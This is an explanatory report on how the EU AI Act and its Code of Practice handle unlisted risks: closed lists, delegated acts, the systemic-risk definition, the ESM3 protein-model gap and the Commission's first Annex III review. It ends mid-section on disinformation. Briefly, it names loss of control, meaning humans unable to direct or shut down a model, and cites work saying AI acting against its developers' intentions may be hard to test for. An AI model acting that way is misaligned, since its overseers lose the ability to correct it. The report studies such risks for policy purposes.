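# Open-ended risk clauses in AI regulation and the procedures for adding new systemic risks

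## What is an open-ended risk clause, and which AI rules contain one?

An open-ended risk clause is a provision in a law or code that requires someone to look for, or act on, risks that the text does not name. Its opposite is a closed list, which limits a duty to the risks or uses listed. Legislators can pair a closed list with an amendment procedure, the steps by which an authority adds, changes or removes entries.

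The rules at a public swimming pool can illustrate the difference between an open-ended risk clause and an amendment procedure. Suppose the rules forbid only running, diving and glass bottles. A visitor who flies a drone low over the water breaks no rule. If the manager may revise the rules every spring, the pool has an amendment procedure, and drones can be banned the next year. If a final rule requires lifeguards to stop anything else that endangers swimmers, the pool has an open-ended clause, and a lifeguard who notices the drone must stop it that same day.

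The European Union's 2024 AI Act combines closed lists of AI uses, procedures for amending those lists, and an open-ended duty on the companies that develop the most advanced models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, explains how to meet that duty, naming four risks and requiring signatories to look for others.

### Why lists are attractive and what they miss

With a closed list of risks, a company knows in advance what it must test and roughly what the testing will cost. That predictability mattered when experts, companies and civil society groups negotiated the Code. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025), the negotiators disagreed over whether to focus on extreme risks or give equal weight to others, such as harm to fundamental rights. The wider scope would have created more uncertainty and made costs harder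 for developers to calculate.

Fixed entries also make tests comparable. Researchers can build a benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) for a named hazard, run it on every model and rank the results. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) traces this practice to capability testing, where a single score and a public leaderboard identify the best model. The paper also cautions that safety benchmarks involve value judgements and social context in a way that capability tests do not, so a ranking may mean less for safety than it does for capability.

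Open-ended clauses also have drawbacks. Hacker et al. review criticism of the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, whose open-ended list of risks leaves room for political pressure and for bargaining by the platforms. A regulator can check whether a developer tested its model's ability to help with biological weapons, but would find it much harder to prove that the developer should have thought of a risk nobody had written down.

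A closed list can fail because a hazard appears after the list is drafted. It can also fail by drawing effort towards the listed risks and away from others. This is an example of the streetlight effect, the tendency to examine what is easy to measure or already named rather than what matters most. The name comes from a joke about a drunk who searches for his keys under a street lamp because the light is there.

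*The Field of AI Alignment*, a forum post from December 2024, applies the joke to AI safety research. It gives one writer's opinion that most people in the field work on easy problems rather than those that might decide whether humanity survives. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives a more specific reason to expect the effect. It argues that evaluators may find human misuse of AI easier to assess than AI systems that act autonomously against their developers' intentions, which may prove intractable to test for. If drafters listed only the risks they could measure, the list would consist mostly of misuse.

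The Code's drafters did not do that, since loss of control is one of their four risks. But the streetlight effect can also occur within a named risk. PhilTech Talks' *The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments*, a talk abstract, criticises tests that question a bare language model about hypothetical scenarios, because AI agents with tools can behave very differently from the model's answers. None of these works measures how a legal list affects developers' effort, so the streetlight effect is so far only a reasonable suspicion about such lists.

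### The two schemes of the AI Act

The Act regulates AI systems based on the risks they pose and general-purpose models based on their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). A general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Google's Gemini, is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. A system is the thing people use, such as a program that sorts job applications, and it may or may not run on a general-purpose model.

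For systems, the Act works with lists of uses. Article 5 prohibits certain practices outright, among them harmful manipulation, the harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities and unfair social scoring. Annex III lists high-risk uses, which the Act permits under conditions. It has eight area headings:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
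- law enforcement
- migration
- administration of justice

*High-risk AI systems*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a system is high-risk under Annex III if someone uses it both in one of these areas and for one of the purposes specified there. (AI in products such as machinery, toys and medical devices can also count as high-risk, by a separate route through product safety law.) Annex III is therefore a closed list in the strict sense. The duties that the annex triggers do not apply to a new use missing from it, however harmful that use turns out to be.

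The Act regulates models differently. Its heavier duties apply only to providers (companies that place models on the market) whose models carry "systemic risk". Under Article 55, these providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The European Commission is reviewing that threshold, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

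### What counts as a systemic risk

The legal definition stands in Article 3(65), which the European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces. A risk must meet three conditions:

- It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced such models.
- It has a significant impact on the Union market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
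- It can spread at scale across the value chain, that is, from the model into the products and services that others build on it.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI but left the definition's wording unchanged, as shown in *Article 3*, a copy of the text from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

The harms in the middle condition cover almost anything. The word "specific" narrows the clause, and Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh set out three ways to read it. On the first reading, the whole category of risk must be unique to the most advanced models. Very little qualifies, because older models can also assist with cyberattacks or disinformation. On the second, the most advanced models need only make a risk significantly more probable or more severe, so help with biological weapons qualifies where those models help an attacker much more than earlier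 ones did. On the third, the risk need only arise from capabilities that advanced models have, even if lesser models share them, so mass discrimination and large-scale false output could qualify too.

The three scholars would prefer a more open definition, but they conclude that the significant-increase test fits the law best, partly because the Commission's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as found only in the most advanced models.

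That conclusion limits the open-ended duty. Even a large, well-documented harm is not a systemic risk if older models cause it just as readily. Hacker and colleagues give the example of image generators that produce fake nude pictures of real people, a harm that non-frontier models have already caused. They also point out that a model can drop out of the "most advanced" group when stronger ones arrive, although its own dangers have not changed.

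Within that limit, the Act leaves open which risks count as systemic, and no article or annex lists them. Its main open-ended risk clause for developers is Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level", including their sources (quoted from Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*).

### The Code of Practice and the AI Office

The four risks commonly called the EU's systemic risks come from the Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and its chairs assumed while drafting that it would cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement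 printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Every signatory to that chapter must assess four specified systemic risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model enables attacks or accidents with such materials, for instance by making weapons much easier to develop.
- **Loss of control:** humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
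- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other means. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. A company that doesn't sign is not bound by the Code's list of four risks, but it is still bound by Article 55, which names no specific risks.

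Sources disagree on whether signatories of the Code get a "presumption of conformity", which would mean that regulators take adherence to the Code as compliance with the law. CSET and Hacker's group both write that they do. According to the European Parliament briefing, only harmonised standards, the technical norms that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, give that presumption, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. The Code is a recognised way of showing compliance, which gives signatories less protection than the presumption would.

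The European Commission's AI Office supervises these models. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures. The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports. When these powers began, the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the Code's four risks as examples of the large-scale harms that providers must address. The notice is not binding, but the Commission evidently does not think those four cover all systemic risks.

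The main dates, drawn mostly from DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* and the Parliament's briefing, are these:

- **1 August 2024:** the AI Act enters into force.
- **2 February 2025:** the prohibitions in Article 5 begin to apply.
- **10 July 2025:** the Commission publishes the Code of Practice.
- **2 August 2025:** the duties of general-purpose model providers begin to apply, as yet without fines.
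- **2 August 2026:** the Commission's enforcement powers over those providers begin.
- **2 December 2027:** the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III begin to apply, after the Digital Omnibus postponed them.

### How an unlisted risk can enter

Under the EU rules, there are three ways a duty can still apply to an unlisted risk, meaning one that a list does not name.

An authority can amend the list, as Parliament and Council did in 2026 when the Digital Omnibus added prohibitions that apply from 2 December of that year. The procedure for Annex III is shorter, because the Commission can change it by delegated act, without a new law. The European Commission (2025) acknowledges a duty to review Annex III every year to assess whether it needs changes. An amendment has the advantage of binding everyone at once, but it takes effect only after someone has noticed the problem and an official process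 has been completed.

A rule can also require the developer to look for risks beyond those listed. Article 55 implies this duty, and Measure 2.1 of the Code makes it explicit by requiring signatories to compile and examine other potentially systemic risks that could stem from their model, in addition to the four specified risks. In principle this is the quickest way to add new risks, because the developer knows the model before anyone outside does. But the developer also bears the cost of whatever it finds. Hacker and his co-authors doubt that developers will in practice give much attention to discrimination, false output or environmental harm, because the Code focuses so clearly on its four named risks. This prediction is based on the structure of the text and can be tested by looking at which risks developers have actually assessed.

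Finally, the Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 members, most of them academics. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send the AI Office a qualified alert, a formal warning with reasons, when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The risk need not be one of the Code's four. An alert concerns a particular model and does not add a risk to any list. After informing the board of member state representatives, the Commission may use its powers to assess the matter, but it does not have to.

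## What can the European Commission change in the AI Act without a new law?

The Commission can rewrite certain parts of the AI Act by delegated act, a binding measure that it adopts under a power granted in the Act itself. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states vote on EU laws, can veto a delegated act, but the Commission does not need their approval. Article 97 names every provision that grants such a power. Several of them deal with technical documentation and conformity checks. The three that matter most for new risks are these:

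- Article 7, on the high-risk uses in Annex III
- Article 51(3), on the thresholds that mark out general-purpose models with systemic risk
- Article 52(4), on the criteria in Annex XIII, which the Commission applies when it designates an individual model

The Digital Omnibus made more than 40 numbered amendments to the Act in 2026 but changed none of these three provisions (text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

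### High-risk uses in Annex III

Article 7(1) lets the Commission add a use to Annex III, or modify one, if the system is intended for use in one of the eight areas already in the annex. The system must also pose a risk to health and safety, or to fundamental rights, at least as great as that posed by the high-risk systems already listed there. The text of the article appears in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

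Article 7 does not specify which of the systems listed in Annex III the Commission must use as the benchmark for risk. The annex covers both software that monitors exams for cheating and software that assesses people at the border, so the Commission has some freedom in choosing its comparison.

To judge the level of risk, it must take eleven criteria into account. Grouped by subject, they cover:

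- the system's purpose, how widely people use it or are likely to, and the data it processes
- how autonomously it acts, and whether a human can override it
- harm it has already caused, or significant concerns that it will, and how far the harm could extend
- whether the people affected depend on the outcome, cannot realistically opt out, or are in a weak position towards whoever uses the system
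- how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome
- the likely benefits to individuals and society
- whether existing EU law already prevents the risk or offers effective redress, leaving aside claims for damages

Software that ranks applicants for a rented flat, for example, falls within an existing high-risk area if rented housing counts as an essential private service. Applicants depend on the result and have less power than the landlord, which favours adding the software to the list of high-risk uses. Existing laws against discrimination might count against adding it. Article 7 gives the criteria no weights, so two careful officials could reach different answers.

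The Commission can act before injuries occur. Documented allegations and other reports can establish "significant concerns", and the Commission can consider uses that are likely to spread as well as those that already have. This is sensible for a mechanism meant to keep up with new risks.

Under Article 7(3), the Commission can remove a use from the Annex III list of high-risk uses only if the system no longer poses significant risks and the removal would not lower the overall level of protection under EU law.

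The Commission can also change which systems listed in Annex III count as high-risk. Article 6 exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, such as one that performs only a narrow procedural task, but a system that profiles people never qualifies. The Commission may add or modify grounds for exemption if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk. It must delete a ground if evidence of the same standard shows that this is necessary for protection. No such change may reduce the overall level of protection. Deleting a ground could bring many systems under the high-risk rules without adding an entry to Annex III.

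### Thresholds and criteria for models

A general-purpose model counts as having systemic risk if a technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities without that evaluation.

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to change the thresholds and to supplement benchmarks and indicators when technology makes this necessary (*Article 51*). This wording is stronger than that of Article 7, which only empowers the Commission to act. Still, the Commission decides when a change is necessary, so the obligation would be hard to enforce.

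Article 51(3) gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments, and these can justify changing the threshold in opposite directions. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given level of ability with less computation. A model could then match today's most capable ones while using fewer than 10^25 operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because a run of 10^25 operations becomes cheaper and the threshold may cover more and more models that are no longer among the most advanced. Both problems arise because the threshold is a fixed number, while the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

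The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when it falls below the training-compute threshold. Annex XIII lists the criteria, including the model's size, training data and computation, the kinds of input and output it handles, its benchmark results and how many users it has. Article 52(4) lets the Commission specify and update those criteria by delegated act. The Commission designates a particular model by individual decision, without a delegated act.

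These powers let the Commission change which models the Act's heavier duties cover, but not which risks a provider must assess. If the Commission cut the threshold to 10^24, more companies would have to comply with Article 55, but the duty would remain just as general. The change could still indirectly widen the range of risks assessed, because a newly covered company might build a different kind of model and identify hazards that the makers of large chatbots had no reason to consider.

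### The procedure and how long it takes

The same steps apply to all three powers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XI*, the Commission must first consult experts chosen by each member state. Once it adopts the act, it notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time. Each then has three months to object, and either can extend the period by three more. An objection from either stops the act. If both say early that they will not object, the act can enter into force sooner.

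Parliament or the Council can also revoke any of the Commission's powers under these three articles at any time, although delegated acts already in force remain valid. The powers were granted for five years from 1 August 2024. They renew automatically for another five years unless either institution objects at least three months before the period ends, which puts the first deadline around the start of May 2029. The Commission must report to both institutions on the delegation about six months before that deadline.

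Article 97 sets no minimum time for consulting experts. The Commission usually publishes a draft delegated act for four weeks of public comment. If drafting, expert meetings and comments took two to three months, and neither Parliament nor the Council extended the objection period, a change could take effect five to six months after work began. With an extension, it would take eight to nine months. These are estimates for a change that the Commission treats as urgent and nobody seriously opposes. Gathering the evidence for a new high-risk use could easily take longer than the whole procedure.

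A change may also enter into force before anyone has to comply with it. The duties for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027, so if a use were added to the annex in autumn 2026, nobody would have to comply for more than a year. A lower compute threshold could have an effect much sooner, because the duties for general-purpose models already apply.

The Digital Omnibus went through the full legislative process in about the same time as a delegated act with an extended objection period. The proposal dates from November 2025, and negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The law entered into force on 27 July, roughly eight months after the proposal.

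That speed was unusual. The negotiators had to finish before 2 August 2026, when the high-risk duties that the Omnibus postponed would otherwise have started. The AI Act took about three years, from a proposal in 2021 to publication in July 2024, according to the European Parliament. A delegated act has a more predictable timetable and a narrow subject. Parliament and the Council can accept or reject it but cannot amend it, so nobody can use it to reopen the rest of the Act.

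### What the powers cannot reach

The Commission cannot use its powers under Article 97 to change the list of prohibited practices in Article 5. Banning AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent therefore required a new law, the Omnibus.

The Commission also cannot add a ninth area to Annex III. For example, a companion chatbot that encourages lonely people to depend on it does not obviously belong in any of the eight existing areas, unless it also does something already listed, such as recognising emotions from biometric data. Even if the Commission had excellent evidence of harm, and the risk exceeded that of every listed use, Article 7 would not allow it to add companion chatbots as such.

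The Act contains no list of systemic risks to amend, so the Commission cannot use a delegated act to make every provider assess, for example, large-scale discrimination. It also cannot change the definitions of "systemic risk" and "general-purpose AI model" by delegated act, since Article 97 includes no power to amend Article 3. The Code of Practice has its own process for changes.

These limits come from Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two founding treaties. It lets a law give the Commission power to supplement or amend only that law's "non-essential elements". The law must also define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegation. Only Parliament and the Council, acting together, can decide the essential elements.

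The treaty does not define "essential". In a 2012 ruling on rules for guarding the EU's sea borders, the Court of Justice held that provisions requiring political choices belong to the legislature. It added that some interferences with fundamental rights are serious enough to need the legislature's involvement.

New prohibitions fit that description well, because weighing a ban against the freedoms it restricts is a political choice. For example, the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law) of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) acknowledge that the ban on sexual imagery interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but describe the interference as justified and proportionate.

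It is less clear whether Article 290 rules out letting the Commission add a ninth area to Annex III. The article does not mention AI, and no court has ruled that the eight existing areas are essential. Parliament and the Council themselves chose to limit the Commission to those areas when they wrote Article 7. They might have been able to grant a wider power if they had defined its limits closely enough to satisfy the Court.

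Whether lawmakers should have given the Commission a wider power depends on how much control to trade for speed. A wider power would let the Commission respond to an unforeseen use without waiting for a legislative majority. But adding an area could impose costs on an entire industry that had no reason to take part in the original debate. Article 290 also makes a veto difficult, since Parliament needs a majority of all its members, including absent ones, and the Council needs a qualified majority of member states. If neither vetoes the act, it takes effect. For models, a further concern is that the Commission would be extending the reach of rules it also enforces.

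Article 7 works well for new uses in areas the legislature has already listed, such as another way of screening job applicants in the area of employment. It does not help with harms in areas the legislature did not think of, which is where a closed list is most likely to fail.

### ESM3: a named risk outside the definition

The rules can fail to cover a risk they name if the model that creates it falls outside the Act's definitions. Biological weapons fall under the Code's four risks, but the provider of a model that might help someone develop them may not have to assess that risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) reaches this conclusion about ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins.

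A user gives ESM3 partial information about a protein, such as a fragment of its amino acid sequence or keywords for its function. The model predicts the missing parts. Researchers can test thousands of variants on a computer before making any in a laboratory. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), is free to download. The versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through the developer's online service, which filters requests for safety.

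Qureshi and colleagues judged the danger of ESM3 by comparing its abilities with the seven steps of a biological attack, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They concluded that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier: designing an agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon.

They ran no experiments and describe their ratings as subjective. They also cite a 2025 paper by Peppin and colleagues, who consider current biological tools unlikely to increase the real-world risk. The evidence for a legal gap is therefore stronger than the evidence that ESM3 is dangerous.

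The gap arises because only a general-purpose model can be a model with systemic risk. Article 3(63) requires that such a model can be built into other companies' products, which is clearly true of ESM3, and that it displays "significant generality". ESM3 performs many tasks, but they all concern proteins, and the Act leaves open whether generality within one field is enough. One recital points towards including ESM3, because it suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data, should count as general. Another points towards excluding it, because its examples involve text, audio, images and video.

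The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models weigh heavily against including ESM3, a model that generates proteins. They suggest that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. Their examples of out-of-scope models include those trained specifically to model physical systems.

There is a difficulty with the computation figure in the paper. Qureshi and colleagues write that the smallest ESM3 used 1.07 × 10^24 operations and learned from 771 billion tokens (units of data). A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six operations per parameter per token:

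- 1.4 billion parameters: 6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21
- 98 billion parameters: 6 × (9.8 × 10^10) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 4.5 × 10^23

To reach 1.07 × 10^24, the small model would have had to pass over its data about 165 times, and the large one fewer than three times. The published figure is therefore probably for the largest version. If so, the freely downloadable model misses the guidelines' 10^23 mark and also fails their language test. Either way, ESM3 is well below the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk.

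The Commission cannot use its delegated powers to extend the systemic-risk rules to models that are not general-purpose. If it lowered the systemic-risk threshold to 10^21 floating-point operations under Article 51(3), the presumption would still apply only to general-purpose models. It could also amend Annex XIII under Article 52(4) to give more weight to biological abilities. The annex already mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output, which suggests that the legislature had biological models in mind. But the Commission uses the annex only to decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risk.

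Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies. The Commission could read "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3 directly. It could revise its guidelines so that they no longer depend on language. Parliament and the Council could amend Article 51 so that a model can carry systemic risk without being general-purpose. The EU could also use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Qureshi and colleagues prefer combining designation with revised guidelines, because the Commission could do both without a slow legislative process.

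The paper treats possible help with biological weapons as evidence of high-impact capabilities. A company could also contest a designation made on this basis by arguing that a model that designs proteins superbly but cannot write a sentence does not match the leading general-purpose models. Only the Court of Justice could settle the question authoritatively.

The Commission can also change a lot through interpretation, as the preferred remedy shows. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and Article 97 gives Parliament and the Council no veto over them, but companies use them to decide whether the law applies.

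Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises the draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems that the Commission published in 2026. Under the draft, connected AI systems count as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. The same applies to AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. This reading would stop a company from avoiding Annex III by splitting a product into parts that look harmless separately, but it would not add a new use to the annex.

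### Delegated acts so far, and those that may reduce duties

As of early October 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted any delegated act under Article 7, Article 51(3) or Article 52(4), or published a draft of one. The compute threshold remains at 10^25 operations, although the Commission has said it is reviewing the figure. The lack of changes to Annex III is easy to understand, since the duties attached to that list do not apply yet. That explanation fits the threshold less well, because providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025.

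One of the new powers the Omnibus gave the Commission concerns Annex XIV, a list of codes that identify which types of AI each independent testing body may certify. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commission may update the codes as technology advances, and the annex already includes one for emerging technologies that no other code covers. The codes are used to organise the testing of AI systems, not to classify systems as high-risk.

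The new Article 2(13) gives the Commission another power, which could reduce protection if used carelessly. It concerns AI in certain regulated products, such as toys and medical devices. Where product law already protects people at least as well, the Commission may limit specific duties under the AI Act, as long as the Act's overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must adopt delegated acts on this by 2 August 2027. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, the purpose is to avoid duplication and reduce paperwork.

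Risk management under Article 9 is among the duties that the Commission may limit. Article 9 has its own open-ended risk clause, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights without listing them. If a delegated act replaced this duty with one from product law, the risks a manufacturer looks for would depend on that law.

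Much will depend on what the Commission accepts as equivalent. Suppose a law on medical devices requires a thorough analysis of physical injury but less scrutiny of whether a diagnostic program works equally well for different ethnic groups. Because Article 2(13) refers to equivalent protection of "health, safety or fundamental rights", a manufacturer might argue that matching the AI Act on safety is enough. The condition that overall protection must not fall is a good answer to that argument, but the Commission will have to apply it to each duty separately.

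The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the Act where only a few provisions apply directly. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the Commission must instead write the relevant AI requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation through delegated acts that apply from 2 August 2028. Most of the protection for AI in machinery will therefore depend on what the Commission puts into those acts.

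## What did the first official review of the AI Act's lists change?

The first review changed neither list. The Commission proposed no additions to Annex III and put about ten kinds of use under observation. It also noted a possible gap in the Article 5 prohibitions, which did not cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Parliament and the Council banned these systems in 2026, but their negotiators had agreed on the ban about two weeks before the Commission issued its findings.

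Article 112(1) of the Act requires the Commission to review each year whether Annex III or the list of prohibited practices needs amending, and to report to Parliament and the Council. The first review was due in August 2025, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) came out on 20 May 2026, more than nine months late.

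The Commission looked for missing uses within the eight existing areas of Annex III, but did not look systematically for missing areas. It did not review the area headings, because the Act gives it until 2 August 2028 to do so.

### Where the evidence came from

The AI Office consulted member states at four meetings in May and June 2025. Most of the states present saw no need to change the prohibitions, and many saw no need to change Annex III. Nine states confirmed their view on the prohibitions in writing, and seven confirmed theirs on Annex III. Their usual reason was that it was too early to tell.

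A public consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and drew 547 responses. Companies sent 150 of them and associations 93, compared with 56 from civil society organisations and 5 from consumer organisations. Just over 10 percent of respondents proposed new prohibitions, and about 20 percent proposed changes to Annex III.

The other 80 or 90 percent include everyone who skipped the question, because the Commission counted them as satisfied. It does not say how many skipped it, so the percentage doesn't show how many respondents endorsed the lists. The consultation was mainly about how to apply the high-risk rules, so many respondents may have had no opinion on what the lists should contain.

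For evidence of actual harm, the Commission used the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses AI to collect reports from public sources, mostly news media. The monitor listed 3,791 incidents from 1 January 2024 to 31 May 2025, which officials sorted as follows. The count for each category is approximate because the Commission gave only rounded shares.

| Category | Share of all incidents | Approximate number |
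|---|---|---|
| Outside the AI Act, or sufficiently covered by other EU law | almost half | under 1,900 |
| Probably covered by the rules for AI in regulated products | 10% | 380 |
| Probably covered by transparency rules, or purely hypothetical | the remainder, a little over 10% | 400 or more |
| Selected for closer analysis: possible prohibited practices | 20% | 760 |
| Selected for closer analysis: areas in Annex III | 10% | 380 |

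The largest category included copyright disputes, privacy violations and military uses. Most of the incidents under product rules involved medical devices and self-driving vehicles.

Officials then checked whether the Act's lists already covered the roughly 1,140 incidents they had selected. The lists covered many of them, such as emotion recognition at work and software that wrongly flagged housing benefit recipients for fraud. Other reports were too brief to classify. A "considerable number" in each group did not clearly match any existing entry. This step matters most for amending the lists, but the Commission gives no percentages for it because it considered the incident summaries too short to support precise figures.

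It also acknowledges that the database is incomplete, contains unverified reports and covers the whole world. Relying on the news adds a further bias, because a fake nude of a celebrity makes headlines, while someone turned down for a flat by a scoring program may never learn that software was involved.

The Commission excluded hypothetical incidents from closer analysis, although Article 7 allows it to consider significant concerns about future harm. Member states and respondents to the consultation could still raise future risks, but the Commission sometimes cited a lack of incidents as a reason to reject their suggestions, as it did with AI for independent learning.

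### What the Commission rejected and what it will monitor

The Commission made the comparison that Article 7 requires when it considered traffic and crowd cameras, though one can disagree with its conclusion. Several incidents involved AI cameras that detect traffic offences or measure crowd density. These uses fall within law enforcement, one of the eight areas, so the Commission could have added them. It compared them with the law enforcement systems already in Annex III and found the risk lower, because traffic offences are usually administrative and carry lighter consequences than crimes.

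It reached no such conclusion about the uses it flagged for monitoring:

- therapy and companion chatbots
- debt collection
- political disinformation
- scams and financial fraud
- malware that could damage critical infrastructure
- dark patterns (interfaces that trick or pressure users) and addictive design
- emotion recognition in sensitive settings such as migration
- decisions by public authorities on permits, for example for driving or owning firearms
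- access to essential services, including tenant screening, utility contracts and types of insurance not already listed
- systems that keep critical infrastructure running but are not safety components

Monitoring places no duty on the companies that make these systems. The Commission expected its guidelines on high-risk systems to settle some cases by explaining what the existing entries cover, particularly for essential services.

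### Therapy and companion chatbots

One member state asked whether self-help chatbots, which offer mental health support, should count as high-risk when they are not medical devices. Consultation respondents repeatedly raised the same concern and extended it to AI companions. The Commission accepted that self-help chatbots affect people's decisions about their mental health and could harm them, but it did not change Annex III.

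It argued that existing rules already deal with part of the problem:

- The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers chatbots intended to treat a disease.
- Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities.
- Annex III already includes emotion recognition, so a chatbot with that function can be high-risk.
- Article 50 requires providers to make clear that users are talking to a machine.
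- Data protection law and the Digital Services Act add safeguards where they apply.

An app sold as a friend for lonely people is probably not a medical device if it works only through text and makes no claim to treat depression. If it doesn't recognise emotions from biometric data, the entry on emotion recognition does not apply either. The prohibition on manipulation and exploitation applies only if someone can show one of these as well as significant harm. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution of 26 November 2025* (2026) explains that the Digital Services Act could cover a chatbot that is part of a service the Commission has designated, such as a very large platform. A separate app usually isn't part of a designated service.

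That leaves data protection law and the notice that the companion is a machine. The notice helps prevent deception, but a user can know that a companion is software and still come to depend on it.

The first condition in Article 7 is that a new use must fall within one of the eight areas. The Commission named no area for self-help chatbots. It wrote that most of them fit none of the listed uses, but this doesn't show whether they meet the condition, because a use that was already listed would not need a new entry.

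The closest area for therapy chatbots is probably essential services. But its entries cover systems that help decide who gets a service, such as credit or public benefits, while a therapy chatbot provides the support itself. If no area fits, the Commission could not add chatbots even with further evidence of harm, and its discussion does not mention this obstacle.

The Commission also did not compare the risk of chatbots with that of any listed system, although it had made such a comparison for traffic cameras. It relied mostly on one of the eleven criteria in Article 7, the one about protection under existing EU law. Several other criteria favour listing chatbots, because their use is spreading, they may process sensitive data, and many users are in a vulnerable position. A reasonable argument against listing them is that a user can delete a companion app, whereas a job applicant cannot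 choose how an employer sorts applications.

For therapy chatbots, the Commission decided to see how the existing provisions work in practice before considering an amendment, and to gather evidence "in the coming years". Smith (2026), in *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, calls this the most revealing part of the review and writes that such products have caused documented deaths in Europe. The Commission's discussion of chatbots mentions no deaths, and chatbots are not among the problems it singled out from the incident data. If Smith is right about the deaths, the Commission should at least have explained how it weighed them, because harm already caused is one of the Article 7 criteria.

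Consumer law may deal with some of these products first. The Commission told Parliament that it planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act, which would cover addictive design and dark patterns, in the last quarter of 2026. The act could restrict how companion apps keep users engaged without classifying the apps as high-risk.

### Debt collection and political disinformation

Debt collection fits the amendment procedure better. Respondents in the consultation said that energy, telecoms and financial companies increasingly use AI to pursue unpaid bills. The Commission thought that these systems could belong under one of two existing areas, essential services or the administration of justice. It could therefore add debt collection by delegated act if it found the risk high enough. It chose instead to monitor how widely companies use the systems and what harm they cause, especially to vulnerable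 consumers.

A "significant number" of incidents involved political disinformation, mostly deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). Under justice and democratic processes, Annex III already lists AI systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour, but the provider of a general-purpose image generator may never have intended it for campaigning.

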